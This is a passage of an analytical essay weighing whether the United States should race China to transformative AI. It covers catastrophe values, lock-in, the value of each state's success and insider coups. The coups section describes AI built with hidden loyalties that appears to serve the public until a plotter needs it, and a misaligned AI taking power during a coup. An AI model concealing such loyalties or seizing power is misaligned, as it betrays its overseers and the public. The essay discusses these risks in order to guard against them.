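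Christiano is also wary of the optimists on this question, who tend to think of AIs as humanity's children and assume they will do something worthwhile with their inheritance. He thinks an AI might be more like a corporation, and a universe devoted to some distorted version of PepsiCo's profits isn't obviously worth having. People may owe a conscious AI decent treatment and still have no reason to welcome what it would do with the universe. He prefers aligned AI even to an AI that would probably be a good successor, because people with aligned AI can think for longer and hand over control later if they decide to.

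*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* goes further than Christiano. It suggests that many people dismiss such futures because they picture a paperclip maximiser, an AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips. Part of its evidence is a Twitter poll run by the post's author, which is weak support for a claim about what a community believes. Even a correct account of where the belief came from wouldn't show that it is false. More importantly, the post observes that the value of aligning AI with human preferences depends on one's moral perspective. For someone who wants the greatest total well-being, no matter whose it is, that value is very uncertain. For someone who cares about the human species, or about the people now alive, alignment is much more clearly good. On a person-affecting view, future digital beings count for nothing because they don't exist yet, so an AI takeover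 that kills everyone stays at zero however well the AIs do afterwards.

The value of an AI takeover could also be below zero. An expanding AI might destroy any life beyond Earth that it could reach, whereas an asteroid that wiped out humanity would not. An AI indifferent to suffering might also create vast numbers of worker programs that can feel pain, if pain were an efficient way to steer them.

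### Futures worse than extinction

The scale allows values below zero. By the gamble test, a future is worth −1 if a 50–50 gamble between it and the reference outcome is exactly as good as extinction. In the 2024 calculation, about 5% of the Chinese draws in a race are below zero. These are all aligned outcomes, in which a state gets what it wants and the result is terrible. Every catastrophic outcome in the calculation is worth exactly 0.

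How far below zero the worst futures lie is a bigger problem than whether they exist. In the table that values the common-sense utopia, Moorhouse and MacAskill assign the worst feasible future a value of −1 under two of three moral views and −10,000 under the third. The third view limits how good a future can be but not how bad. This view is not far-fetched, since making a dystopia twice as large, or its suffering more intense, always seems to make it worse.

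These two figures have very different consequences for the choice between racing and standing aside. Racing might add to the chance of the worst future, for instance because a hurried state is more likely to come under a tyrant's control. If that future is worth −1, an extra chance of about 1.8% cancels racing's advantage of 0.03. If it is worth −10,000, an extra chance of three in a million is enough. Both calculations take the reference outcome as the best feasible one. Nobody can estimate the chance of a tyranny to the nearest millionth, so someone who accepts −10,000 will get no usable answer from the rest of the calculation and would do better to ask which policy makes the worst futures less likely.

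The same person may also favour extinction, as Moorhouse and MacAskill point out about views of this type. If a terrible future is bad enough, a tiny chance of it outweighs a large chance of a near-perfect one, so extinction is the safest choice. They consider this consequence strange and count it against such views, although it hardly refutes them.

Part of MacAskill's response to the worry about suffering is that he expects people to create terrible things less often than they miss opportunities to create good ones. He also notes that practical ways to reduce the risk of astronomical suffering are hard to find. He therefore suspects, though he is far from certain, that making good futures better should usually take priority over preventing the worst ones. It is unclear whether this applies to a race between states, because his judgement is about how to direct effort across all futures,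 and terrible things might be most likely in a race.

### Life before the end

A history that ends in extinction still contains good lives, including the ones people are living now, so its total value isn't zero. Usually this makes no difference. If every option leads to the same lives up to the moment when somebody builds transformative AI, those lives add the same amount to each option, so they don't change the ranking. The zero then stands for the value of everything that happens from that moment on.

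But the 2024 calculation compares options that reach that moment at different dates. On average, standing aside gives everyone about twelve more years before it. Those years don't cancel out, so they need a separate term, whose size depends on the value of an earlier or later arrival.

Extinction would also be worse if it took several painful years than if it happened overnight. This difference is tiny for someone who counts all future generations, but it could be noticeable on a person-affecting view, because the scale then covers only the lives of the people who would go through the extinction.

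### When extinction is no loss, or an enormous one

Moral views differ greatly over how much is lost if humanity dies out. On the *total view*, a population's value is the sum of everyone's well-being, so the loss includes all the good lives that could have followed, perhaps for millions of years and across many galaxies. On a person-affecting view, the loss is the remaining years of the roughly eight billion people alive today. The first loss may be many billions of times larger than the second.

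The scale doesn't show this difference. Each person puts extinction at 0 and the reference outcome at 1, whether the distance between them is eight billion lives or around 10^30. This is legitimate within the calculation because every term is a fraction of the same distance. Someone who holds the total view and someone who holds a person-affecting view should agree on whether to race if they agree on all the fractions. They disagree when the comparison includes anything measured in other units, such as money, civil liberties or ten more years before the technology arrives. On the total view, almost any such sacrifice is justified by a slightly lower chance of extinction.

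But the two people are unlikely to agree on the fractions. Bad government for the first generation after transformative AI could make up most of what matters on a person-affecting view but, unless it lasted, almost nothing on the total view. *Critical-level views* also change the fractions, because they count a life as an addition only if its well-being exceeds some positive level, and as a subtraction if it falls short. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that a future full of happy but very short-lived digital beings might then have negative value, even though none of those beings would regret existing.

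The scale stops working if extinction and the reference outcome are equally good, because there is no difference in value between them to divide into units. A strict negative utilitarian, who counts only suffering, thinks no future can be better than extinction. They can keep extinction at 0 but have to give the consortium's success a negative number, which reverses the ranking of policies much as in the table with the minus signs.

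Many people aren't sure which of these views is right and would like to average over them. The choice of 0 and 1 is arbitrary within a single moral view, but using the same 0 and 1 for every view when averaging assumes that each view has equally much at stake between extinction and the best future.

Moorhouse and MacAskill show how much this claim can affect a comparison between two options. The cautious option has a 90% chance of the common-sense utopia and a 5% chance each of eutopia and extinction. The ambitious option has a 70% chance of eutopia, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. They divide their confidence equally among the three views in their table. If extinction is 0 and the best feasible future is 1 on every view, the −10,000 dominates the average, and the ambitious option comes out far worse than extinction. If they instead give the views equal influence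 by equalising how widely their values vary, the cautious option comes out slightly ahead. A third method compares the views in pairs using judgements they share, such as how bad a given amount of suffering is, and the ambitious option then comes out much better than the cautious one.

They reject the first method for a reason independent of these results. In the 1920s, astronomers discovered that the universe is vastly larger than they had thought. On a view that values every galaxy, this made the best feasible future enormously better. If that future must always be worth 1, everything of a known size on Earth becomes worth almost nothing on that view, and the view loses nearly all its influence over ordinary decisions. It seems absurd that a moral view should matter less because more turned out to be at stake.

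niplav's numbers avoid the problem because they represent a single set of judgements. A reader who wants to combine several moral views should run the sum separately for each and see whether they favour the same policy. If they do, the reader doesn't need to compare the stakes at all.

### Replacing zero with another number

The doubts about survivors, successors and suffering are all doubts about the average value of a catastrophe, *m*. The expected value of an attempt is then (1 − *c*) × *V* + *c* × *m*, so each branch of the 2024 calculation changes by its average catastrophe risk times *m*.

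The average risk in the race branch is 14.7%, since the United States wins 53% of races at a 10% risk and China wins the other 47% at a 20% risk. The risk is 15% when China builds alone and 2% for the consortium. The table applies several values of *m* to the published means. Its last column gives the chance of forming a consortium at which racing and standing aside to seek one are equally good, if China builds alone when the attempt fails.

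| Value of a catastrophe (*m*) | Race | China alone | Consortium | Break-even chance of a consortium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | −0.716 | −0.778 | 0.780 | 4% |
| −1 | 0.607 | 0.572 | 0.960 | 9% |
| 0 (as published) | 0.754 | 0.722 | 0.980 | 12% |
| 0.25 | 0.791 | 0.760 | 0.985 | 14% |
| 0.5 | 0.828 | 0.797 | 0.990 | 16% |
| 0.9 | 0.886 | 0.857 | 0.998 | 21% |

Racing beats letting China build alone in every row, usually by about 0.03. The two branches have nearly equal risks, so *m* changes the value of both by nearly the same amount. Letting China build alone would be better than racing only if a catastrophe were worth about ten times as much as the consortium's success, which nobody believes.

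The consortium's value is much more sensitive to *m*, because its main advantage is avoiding catastrophe. With Christiano's guess of 0.25 for *m*, its lead over racing falls from 0.226 to 0.194. At 0.9, the upper end of what he thinks possible, the lead is only 0.11, and an American government would need a 21% chance of forming a consortium to justify giving up racing for the attempt. At −10, a 4% chance would be enough. Benjamin, the sceptic in niplav's dialogue, could accept that the chance of success is 10%, but not that it is 20%. At 10%, he should seek the consortium if he thinks an AI catastrophe would be as bad as −1, and keep racing if he thinks it would be neutral or better.

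The first comparison is stable only because of niplav's inputs. If the risk of catastrophe were instead 60% for either state in a race and 45% when China builds alone, standing aside would beat racing by about 0.12 with *m* at 0. Any change in *m* would then move that gap by 15% of the change, so the lead would be 0.27 with *m* at −1. If *m* were above about 0.77, racing would come out ahead, because a catastrophe would be nearly as good as a Chinese success.

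A higher *m* also makes who wins matter more relative to the risk. When a catastrophe is worth 0, an American attempt with a risk of up to about 33% can still match a Chinese attempt with a 20% risk. The limit rises to about 47% when a catastrophe is worth 0.5 and falls to about 26% when it is worth −1. People who expect AI successors to do well therefore have more reason to accept extra risk so that the state they prefer wins, while people who fear something worse than extinction have less.

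This analysis uses the same value of *m* for every developer, but the real values could differ. A careful project that narrowly failed at alignment might leave behind an AI with some concern for people, while a reckless project's AI might have none. With niplav's published inputs, standing aside would be better than racing if a catastrophe after a race were worth 0 and one after China had built alone and at its own pace were worth more than about 0.21.

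## Why it might matter which state controls aligned AI

In the 2024 calculation, an American success in a race is worth 0.95 and a Chinese success 0.80. A gap that wide makes sense only if the developer's identity affects a large part of the future. Britain led the industrial revolution and came to rule nearly a quarter of the world's people, but two centuries after that revolution began, its empire was almost gone. Anyone who thinks transformative AI would give its first developer more lasting influence has to explain how.

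The usual explanation has four steps. The first state to build transformative AI gains a decisive advantage over the others. It uses that advantage to take control of all or much of the world. Control then rests with particular people, who might be an elected government, a party leadership or the head of a company. Finally, those people *lock in* their values or institutions, so that later generations can't change them. Britain arguably completed equivalents of the first three steps for a while, but it never locked in its values or institutions.

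If each step had a 70% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones had held, the chance that all of them held would be only about 24%. Even if only the last step failed, so that a state dominated the world for fifty years and then lost its power, which state it was would still matter a great deal on a person-affecting view.

### From first place to control

A lead in AI could grow because the leader can use its AI to help design the next one. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), which sets out two scenarios for that year, argues that whoever has the most computing power can run more experiments, find better algorithms sooner and extend their lead. Anthropic also expects advanced AI to speed up research on chips, biotechnology and materials. A state that got far enough ahead might have a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning no rival could stop it from doing what it wanted.

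But the state with the best model doesn't necessarily gain the most from AI. Anthropic also warns that "race" is a misleading word, because there is no finish line. In the scenario it prefers, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead in 2028, and China has comparable ones by 2029 or 2030. In the other, Chinese models are a few months behind, but China adopts them faster across its economy and army, and the balance of power shifts towards Beijing.

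The first step in this chain could fail if other states catch up quickly. Anthropic accuses Chinese laboratories of using smuggled chips, renting restricted ones abroad, and "distilling" American models, which means training their own models on the answers of better American ones. In *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, a 2025 discussion on the forum LessWrong about the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) and the US government (USG), one participant thinks people rarely face a choice between AGI in America and AGI in China. In their view, the choice is more often whether China gets there six to twelve months after America or three to six months after.

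The value of a six-month lead depends on what AI can do in six months. If it could do ten years of weapons research in that time, the follower might face weapons it could not defend against. But the leader would still have to build them, and China has a larger manufacturing industry than the United States.

Nuclear weapons are an obstacle at the second step. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, an essay on how movements like Nazism and Stalinism could affect the far future, points out that North Korea, with an economy of only about $30 billion, deters far richer countries. The essay suggests that defence may stay easier than attack even after AGI. It also cites the forecasting site Metaculus, whose users give a 74% chance that transformative AI will be multipolar, with several powers in control rather than one.

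The leader might also choose not to use its advantage. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949, and it didn't use force to stop the Soviet Union from building a bomb. To stay ahead permanently, a state would have to prevent every rival from building comparable AI, either by force or through an agreement that inspectors could verify.

If several powers survive, which of them builds aligned AI first affects only how much of the future each one shapes. Who wins then matters less, but the future isn't necessarily safe. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* warns that a cruel regime could cause astronomical suffering even if it controlled only 1% of the accessible universe. That danger would remain if the United States won but left such a regime in place.

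### How lock-in could happen

Past dictatorships ended because their rulers died, their supporters deserted, or foreign armies invaded. According to *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, internal protest has never overthrown the most totalitarian regimes. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, while the Nazis and the Khmer Rouge fell to foreign armies.

Advanced AI could remove each of these ways out. A ruler with automated surveillance and weapons could crush opposition without depending on anyone's loyalty. Strong defences could keep foreign armies away. The ruler might even avoid dying, through drastic life extension or by running a copy of their brain on a computer. China's market reforms began only after Mao's death in 1976, and might never have happened if he had been able to rule for another thousand years.

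Those reforms also support the main objection to lock-in, that political systems change. In little more than a century China has gone from an empire to a weak republic, then to revolutionary communism, and then to a market economy under one party. Someone who extrapolated from the Chinese leadership of 1966 would have been badly wrong about 1996. niplav has likewise doubted that the effects of national origin last, with the phrase "If Carthage had won". A Carthaginian victory over Rome would have changed the next few centuries, but nobody can say whether people today would be better or worse off.

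These examples are weaker evidence than they look, because neither Rome nor Mao could stop later generations from making changes. They do show that people tend to overestimate how long a regime's present character will last when the regime has no way to preserve it. Rulers who did have a way might also choose to leave some things open to change. A Chinese leadership with superintelligent advisers could change its mind about a great deal, although fanatics are less likely to, since they see doubt as a kind of betrayal.

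Lock-in is a problem for democracies too. Suppose that a democracy has a 1% chance in each decade of turning into a dictatorship, and that AI makes dictatorships permanent. Its chance of surviving *n* decades is 0.99<sup>*n*</sup>, which is about 90% after a century but below 1% after 4,600 years. On these assumptions, an American success would only postpone the dictatorship unless the risk fell almost to zero. To keep the ability to change course, people might therefore have to lock in a few things, such as fair elections and the right to dissent.

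### The case against Chinese control

Repression is the most direct reason to fear Chinese control. Anthropic writes that Chinese security agencies in Xinjiang already combine facial recognition, biometric records and monitoring of communications. Governments have always needed people to watch and arrest others, which has limited how much they could repress. Powerful AI might remove that limit, and China could sell the same tools to other autocrats.

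Anthropic's argument is about the years around the arrival of transformative AI. Someone who cares about the next million years also needs to know whether the repression would last, and there is some reason to think it would ease. Governments police opinion largely because they are afraid of losing power. If AI made the party's rule unshakeable and everyone knew it, the party would have less to fear from a protest. Drones could stop an armed rebellion before it began, so the party would have less need to arrest people for what they said.

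Other common objections to CCP rule also weaken somewhat over a very long period. Persecution might affect a shrinking share of the population, though for the grim reason that the government had assimilated its minorities or excluded them when it settled new worlds. Superintelligent planners might run a centralised economy without disasters like the Great Leap Forward. The average person could then be fairly well off.

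This is an optimistic guess. Authoritarian governments have rarely loosened control once they were secure, and free speech is worth less if it can't change anything. The guess is also based on the welfare of a society's members, so people who value democracy, diversity or human rights for their own sake would rate the same future much lower.

Even with high average welfare, a future under CCP rule might miss most of the possible value. The best futures may depend on moral ideas that nobody has had yet. Over recent centuries people have come to care more about the interests of peasants, women, ethnic minorities and animals, often after a few eccentrics had publicly argued that they should. A society with open argument and competing centres of power is more likely to keep developing such ideas than one whose leader's thought is official doctrine. The problem seems to be the political system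 rather than Chinese culture, because Taiwan shares much of that culture and is a liberal democracy.

Some of the other evidence for Western moral leadership is thin. China came last of 24 large countries in one ranking of charitable giving, at 0.03% of GDP, compared with 1.44% in the United States, but many Chinese people expect families or the state to do what charities do elsewhere. Western countries seem more open to caring about animals, but the United States factory-farms animals on an enormous scale.

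How much a lack of moral progress would matter depends on whether there is a limit on how good a future can be. If there is, a comfortable, stagnant future under the CCP could be close to the best possible, much like Moorhouse and MacAskill's common-sense utopia. If there isn't, that future would be almost worthless, but so would an American-led one, unless its pluralism led people to something far better than comfort.

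Institutions also matter before anything is locked in. In *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, one participant argues that American voters, courts, journalists and non-profits could restrain a reckless project or stop someone from using an early AGI to take over. The participant also expects the world to hear less about accidents and bad decisions in China, and cites the government's suppression of information about the origins of COVID-19. Another participant replies that the top laboratories publish little wherever they are.

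A third participant points out that Americans will get a couple of chances to change direction before the long-term future is settled, while the Chinese may get none. This advantage shrinks if transformative AI comes soon. If it arrives in 2028, as Anthropic expects, Americans will have at most one more presidential election before then.

The historical record of mass killing also favours democracies. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* attributes 60% of deaths from mass violence since 1800 to totalitarian regimes, 30% to other authoritarian ones and less than 3% to democracies. The paper says that its classifications were made by non-historians and that many are uncertain. Democracies were also rare for most of the period, so they had fewer opportunities to kill. Even so, the difference is too large for either problem to explain easily. This record is a stronger argument against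 a ruler like Mao than against China's present government, which is much less violent than Mao's was.

### A survey on eternal punishment

The same essay reports a survey of 3,082 adults in the United States, Britain, China, Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia on whether people would want to create something like hell. The analysis includes only 1,084 of them (about 35%) because the researchers excluded people who failed attention checks, admitted to answering dishonestly, gave impossible birth years or contradicted themselves badly on numerical questions.

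One statement was that if hell didn't exist, people should create it to punish everyone evil with extreme suffering forever. The headline figure counts only people who agreed with this, chose "Forever" when asked how long the most evil people should suffer unbearable pain, and thought that at least 1% of humanity deserved this. Between 11% and 14% of respondents in the United States, Britain and Pakistan met all three conditions, compared with 19–25% in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. With two similar statements, about a system that causes deserving people endless pain, the ranges were 7–11% and 16–24%.

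Taken at face value, these results count against Chinese control, because advanced AI could make such wishes achievable. But the authors warn that answers to such abstract questions are unreliable, that the translations may differ in meaning, and that online samples don't represent whole countries. Many participants also gave inconsistent answers. If the remaining respondents were evenly divided among the six countries, each would have about 180, and sampling error alone could move a country's figure by five or six percentage points either way (own calculation).

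The results don't follow political systems, either. Pakistan's results are close to Britain's, and Turkey's are close to China's. In any case, the Chinese public wouldn't decide what a Chinese superintelligence did. Agreeing that people should create hell correlated modestly with sadism and with several measures of fanaticism (coefficients of about 0.25 to 0.37), so the personality of whoever ends up in charge may matter more than their nationality.

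### Reasons to doubt that American control would be better

China might share the wealth from AGI more fairly than the United States. A participant in *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* argues that the gains from American productivity have gone mostly to the very rich for fifty years, while workers' wages have stagnated. On this view, American AGI would leave most people powerless and at best living on a basic income. The CCP is at least nominally communist and has already limited the power of its billionaires.

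The reply in the same discussion is that Xi Jinping has a mixed record on redistribution. His "Common Prosperity" campaign aims to reduce inequality, but he opposes what he calls "welfarism" and has preferred to revive the economy by investing in strategic industries rather than giving consumers more to spend. His attitude might change if AGI made China vastly richer. American attitudes might change too, perhaps faster, because voters who had lost their jobs to AI could elect a government that promised to support them.

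If transformative AI made the world a hundred times richer, even a tiny share of its output would keep everyone comfortable. The important question is whether the people in control would give everyone else even that much. Governments have usually had practical reasons to look after their populations, since they needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Once AI can do all this work, people who can't vote will depend on their rulers' goodwill.

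There is also a risk of judging America by its ideals and China by its conduct. Another participant in the LessWrong discussion objects that a long defence of the United States described the values of ordinary Americans but judged China by its leaders. An American superintelligence would follow whoever had authority over it at the time, not necessarily the Constitution or the median voter. The participants disagree about whether Donald Trump is an aberration or representative of the leaders American elections produce.

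Another argument is that superintelligence would be so powerful that differences between human political systems would hardly matter, and the AI's character would depend more on culture and on the psychology of a few individuals. The participant who defends this view at length also notes that Chinese AI models often express Western-sounding attitudes because of their training text. If the AI is aligned, however, what it absorbed in training would affect the future mainly where the people directing it left it some discretion.

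### Views from China and from third countries

China's public reply to the American argument is often about motives. *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, treats Anthropic's paper as closer to lobbying than research. It accuses Anthropic of belittling Chinese companies, trying to get Washington to restrict them, and seeking more sales abroad. It adds that Anthropic's models cost two to three times as much to use as comparable OpenAI models, and dozens of times as much as those of the Chinese company DeepSeek. Anthropic does have these interests, but the commentary explicitly sets aside the merits of Anthropic's proposals and doesn't respond to the charge about Xinjiang.

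*Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, from ChinAI, a newsletter on Chinese AI, objects instead to the certainty of Anthropic's paper. It compares Anthropic's policy writing to a religious dogma whose believers refuse to consider contrary evidence.

*Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* offers a more substantial defence of the Chinese system. It argues that American democracy tries to prevent dictatorship by giving each individual a vote, while the Chinese Communist Party claims to represent the masses, who will force it to change course if a leader becomes an unpopular dictator. China's government did abandon its strict COVID-19 policy under pressure from protests and economic damage. But such pressure works because a government needs its people's cooperation, which AI could make unnecessary.

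About four in five people are neither American nor Chinese. On a person-affecting view, most of the value of either state's success therefore depends on how that state would treat foreigners. The person who started the LessWrong discussion is from neither country and asks what life would be like for a non-citizen under each. One argument in favor of the United States is that it has immigrants from nearly everywhere, who often feel some loyalty to their relatives' countries, whereas most Chinese citizens are Han Chinese.

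American conduct abroad gives foreigners reason for caution. In a comment on *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, a Chinese-Indonesian doctoral student in sociology recalls the anti-communist purges of 1965–66, which killed 500,000 to one million Indonesians with encouragement and intelligence support from Western powers. A co-author of the essay agrees that the United States bears substantial responsibility for those deaths. The co-author blames fanatical anti-communism, and argues that such crimes violate liberal principles and that a free press, courts and elections help democracies recognise and correct them.

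Another reader replies that communists make the same excuse when they say their leaders betrayed the cause. The author answers that communism concentrates power in one party by design, whereas American officials had to hide their Cold War operations from Congress and the public. This difference is real, but it did little for the Indonesian victims, who had no vote in American elections and died long before the documents became public. If a mistake of that kind came just before lock-in, there might be no later chance to correct it.

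### Seizure of power by insiders

All these comparisons assume that if the United States built aligned AI first, its institutions would remain in charge. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) questions this assumption, warning that a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize power, including in an established democracy. The most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the companies or government projects that build the most advanced AI.

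Today even dictators need other people, as *AI-enabled coups* points out. An army needs soldiers and a government needs civil servants, and a coup can fail because enough of them refuse to take part. Forethought's summary of the report lists three ways in which AI could remove this protection:

- Leaders could replace staff with AI systems that are loyal to them alone.
- Somebody could build hidden loyalties into an AI, so that it appears to serve the public until a plotter needs it.
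- A few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to develop weapons, plan strategy, persuade the public and break into computers.

Anthropic makes a similar point about human enforcers, but only to explain why the CCP would be dangerous if it had powerful AI. The reasoning applies equally to an American president or Anthropic's own management. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* argues that the danger may be especially acute in the United States, because a few companies there have the most advanced AI.

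Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI projects enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties and share their best systems with several other parties. They also want governments to supervise the projects more closely and to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. Competition with China could make some of these safeguards harder to keep. A government that merged its laboratories into one secret project to win would have fewer independent suppliers and fewer outsiders watching the project.

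A successful coup would still be an aligned outcome, so the chance of one changes the value of an American success. Let *q* be the chance that an American success ends in rule by a small group, *D* the value of the future if democracy survives, and *T* the value if it doesn't. An American success is worth (1 − *q*) × *D* + *q* × *T*. If a Chinese success is also worth *T*, because power there is already concentrated, America's advantage is (1 − *q*) × (*D* − *T*). A 50% chance of a coup would halve that advantage. It could disappear if an American usurper would be worse than the Chinese leadership, which would at least have some experience of governing.

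A coup could also raise catastrophe risk. One comment on *AI-enabled coups* argues that an attempted coup would make it very easy for a misaligned AI to take power for itself. The plotters would have to trust their AI with the means to overthrow a government, and they couldn't easily ask other people to help control it, since those are the people they would be plotting against. The comment concedes that if an AI seizes a country for somebody and then hands over the power, alignment seems to be working.

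## Putting numbers on each state's success

The formula requires a number for the value of each state's success. Someone can weigh the arguments about Chinese and American control and still not know how much extra risk of extinction they would accept to get the state they prefer. They can find a number by choosing between hypothetical options.

### Finding the ratio

Suppose someone who would rather the United States led has to choose between two options. In the first, China builds transformative AI and is certain to keep control of it. In the second, the United States makes an attempt that ends in either extinction or an aligned outcome. They will probably choose the American attempt if the chance of extinction is 1%, and the Chinese success if it is 60%. They can then try risks in between, such as 30%, then 10%, then 20%, until the two options seem equally good. If that happens at 20%,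 a Chinese success is worth 80% as much to them as an American one.

The 2024 calculation assigns a value of 0.85 to success by China building alone and 0.95 to American success, a ratio of about 0.89. Anyone who accepts those values should be willing to take a risk of up to about 11% to replace a certain Chinese success with an American attempt. This is the gamble that defines the scale, except that it compares the two states directly, without the consortium.

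The answer is useful only if the person imagines both attempts happening at the same date, and treats the Chinese future as an average over everything that might follow a Chinese success, not the worst case. Fear of death can also distort the answer. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper on how to improve the long-term future, reports from straw polls that people generally refuse a 50% chance of death in exchange for an indefinitely long life of the best possible experiences, but cautions that this may reflect a desire not to die rather than a low opinion of the long life. Someone who refuses even a 1% risk of extinction may likewise be reacting to the prospect of dying soon, not comparing two long-term futures.

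It helps to estimate the number a second way, by averaging over scenarios. Suppose someone gives a Chinese success a 30% chance of leading to a relaxed and open society worth 1, a 60% chance of comfortable one-party rule worth 0.7, and a 10% chance of a cruel tyranny worth −0.5. The average is 0.67. If an American success is worth 0.95, they should accept a risk of up to about 29% to replace a certain Chinese success with an American one. If they said when asked directly that they would accept at most 10%, they need to revise either that answer or one of the scenarios.

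### How much American risk is acceptable

A real Chinese attempt would carry its own risk of catastrophe. The American attempt is at least as good if:

**(1 − American risk) × American value ≥ (1 − Chinese risk) × Chinese value**

As long as the American value is positive, dividing both sides by it and rearranging gives the highest acceptable American risk:

**1 − (1 − Chinese risk) × (Chinese value ÷ American value)**

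The table applies this rule to four ratios. The last column uses the 15% risk that niplav gives China when it builds alone.

| Chinese value ÷ American value | Acceptable American risk if China's success is certain | Acceptable American risk if China's risk is 15% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.89 | 11% | 24% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 58% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 92% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% |

The 0.1 row applies to people who say that a future under the Chinese Communist Party would be almost worthless. They would have to prefer an American attempt with an 11 in 12 chance of killing everyone to a Chinese attempt with an 85% chance that people survive. Some may accept this, but many will find that their ratio is higher than they thought.

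The lower the ratio, the less it matters how careful China is. At a ratio of 0.89, raising China's risk from zero to 15% adds 13 percentage points to the acceptable American risk, but at 0.1 it adds only about two. If the ratio is negative, even certain extinction has a higher expected value than a Chinese attempt.

The rule assumes that the state that makes the attempt will be first. In niplav's race, the United States wins only about 53% of the time, and China's risk is higher and its success less valuable than if it built alone. With those inputs, racing beats letting China build alone only if the American risk is below about 16%, not 24% (own calculation).

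The same trade-off arises for humanity as a whole. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) estimates the value of the future as the chance that humanity survives ("Surviving") multiplied by the average value of the future if it does ("Flourishing"). *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a strong world government that would remove a 1% risk of extinction from bioterrorism but make civilisation permanently 5% less valuable. Forming it would be a mistake, because a 5% loss of value is worth accepting only to avoid an extinction risk of more than 5%.

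### Why niplav's two values are so close

niplav knows that 0.8 for a Chinese success in a race, against 0.95 for an American one, will strike readers as high. After joking about being a paid agent of the party, niplav gives several reasons for it.

niplav thinks extinction is probably so bad that any decent future is far better, and that most of the possible value lies in settling the reachable universe after a long period of moral reflection, which niplav expects nearly all governments to handle poorly. Which state builds the AI may also matter little in the long run, unless a really good future depends on philosophical skill and liberal societies have much more of it. niplav would be "pretty surprised" if liberal societies had that advantage.

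The other reasons are about China and America as they are now. niplav doesn't think Xi Jinping is as uncaring as the worst dictators, and says the People's Republic hasn't started wars or killed large parts of its population. (This is truer of Xi's rule than of the People's Republic as a whole, which invaded Vietnam in 1979 and caused a famine under Mao that killed tens of millions.) niplav calls the treatment of the Uyghurs a glaring exception and leaves how bad it is to a separate estimate.

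niplav also wouldn't give up 10% of a lifespan to avoid living as an average Chinese citizen does. This is a small elicitation in itself. If a life's value is proportional to its length, the remark implies that an ordinary life in China is worth more than 90% as much as the life niplav would otherwise lead. But it covers only the average citizen of today's China, and a government with transformative AI might treat people very differently.

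niplav sees a 35% chance that the people who control an American AI will ignore the public and take power for themselves. This is hard to fit with the other numbers. If rule by American usurpers were worth 0.8, the same as a Chinese success in a race, an American success without a power grab would have to be worth about 1.03 for the American average to reach 0.95. So niplav must believe either that American usurpers would do better than the Chinese leadership, or that an American success without usurpers would do better than the consortium does on average. Both beliefs are defensible, but most readers would not have noticed the choice without the numbers.

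The value of a Chinese success rises to 0.85 when nobody is racing. niplav expects that a government with more time would reflect more on moral questions, perhaps consult its population, and have more chance to reverse an attempted power grab.

### When the spread matters

In niplav's bell curve for a Chinese success in a race, extinction lies 1.6 standard deviations below the mean, so about 5% of the draws are worse than extinction. If China builds alone, about 3% are.

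The curve makes these bad futures only mildly bad. Their mean value is about −0.2, so together they lower the average value of a Chinese success by only about 0.01. If 1% of Chinese successes were instead worth −10, the average would fall from 0.8 to about 0.69. A bell curve of this width is therefore a poor model for anyone whose main fear is an extreme tyranny.

The curves also overlap heavily. If we draw one value from each state's distribution for a race, the Chinese value is higher in about 39% of pairs. By these numbers, niplav moderately prefers American success but has a lot of doubt about that preference.

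Widening a curve without moving its mean doesn't change the expected value if risk and value are independent, but it does if the two are linked. Suppose China's government is equally likely to be careful, with a catastrophe risk of 10%, or careless, with a risk of 30%, and its success is equally likely to be worth 1.2 or 0.4. The average risk is 20% and the average value is 0.8, so independence gives an expected value of 0.64. If the careful government is also the one that would use aligned AI well, the expected value rises to (0.9 × 1.2 + 0.7 × 0.4) / 2 = 0.68, because catastrophe is then more likely to prevent the worse future than the better one. If the careful government would instead make poor use of its success, perhaps because it is timid about everything, the expected value is only 0.60.

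Such a link changes the main comparison only modestly. If risk and value had a correlation of −0.5 for every developer, racing's lead over letting China build alone would shrink from about 0.032 to 0.024. With a correlation of +0.5, it would grow to about 0.039 (own calculation).

The shape of the curve can matter more. Replacing the bell curve with one of the long-tailed lognormals that Benjamin prefers, while keeping the mean at 0.8, leaves the expected value unchanged but lowers the median to 0.68. This matters if the person who supplied the 0.8 was thinking of a typical Chinese success, which is closer to the median than to the mean. A lognormal with a median of 0.8 and the same relative spread has a mean of 0.94.

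If we treat all of niplav's values as medians in this way, racing comes to about 0.823 and letting China build alone to about 0.818. Racing's lead almost disappears because a lognormal's mean exceeds its median by more when the spread is wider, and niplav, knowing little about China, gave it the widest curves.

An ordinary lognormal is a poor model of how much value future societies get from their resources. It allows no negative values, but *Beyond Existential Risk* points out that people can use resources to produce suffering. It also has no upper limit, although the laws of physics probably limit how much value anyone can get from a given amount of matter and energy. Shifting the lognormal to the left would allow for negative values, but the result would still depend on the thickness of the upper tail, which nobody has measured.

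### If almost every future falls far short

Moorhouse and MacAskill put the *best feasible future* at the top of their scale and define it as one that goes better than 99.99% of the possibilities. A *near-best future*, or eutopia, has at least 90% of that value, and a *mostly-great future* has at least 50%. They argue that very few futures are even mostly great unless people deliberately aim for the best outcome.

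Part of their reasoning is that one flaw can ruin an otherwise excellent future. They illustrate this by treating value as the product of several independent factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average future scores about 0.03, while a future better than 99.9% of the others scores about 0.48. Only about 1.5% of futures score at least half of 0.48 (own calculation).

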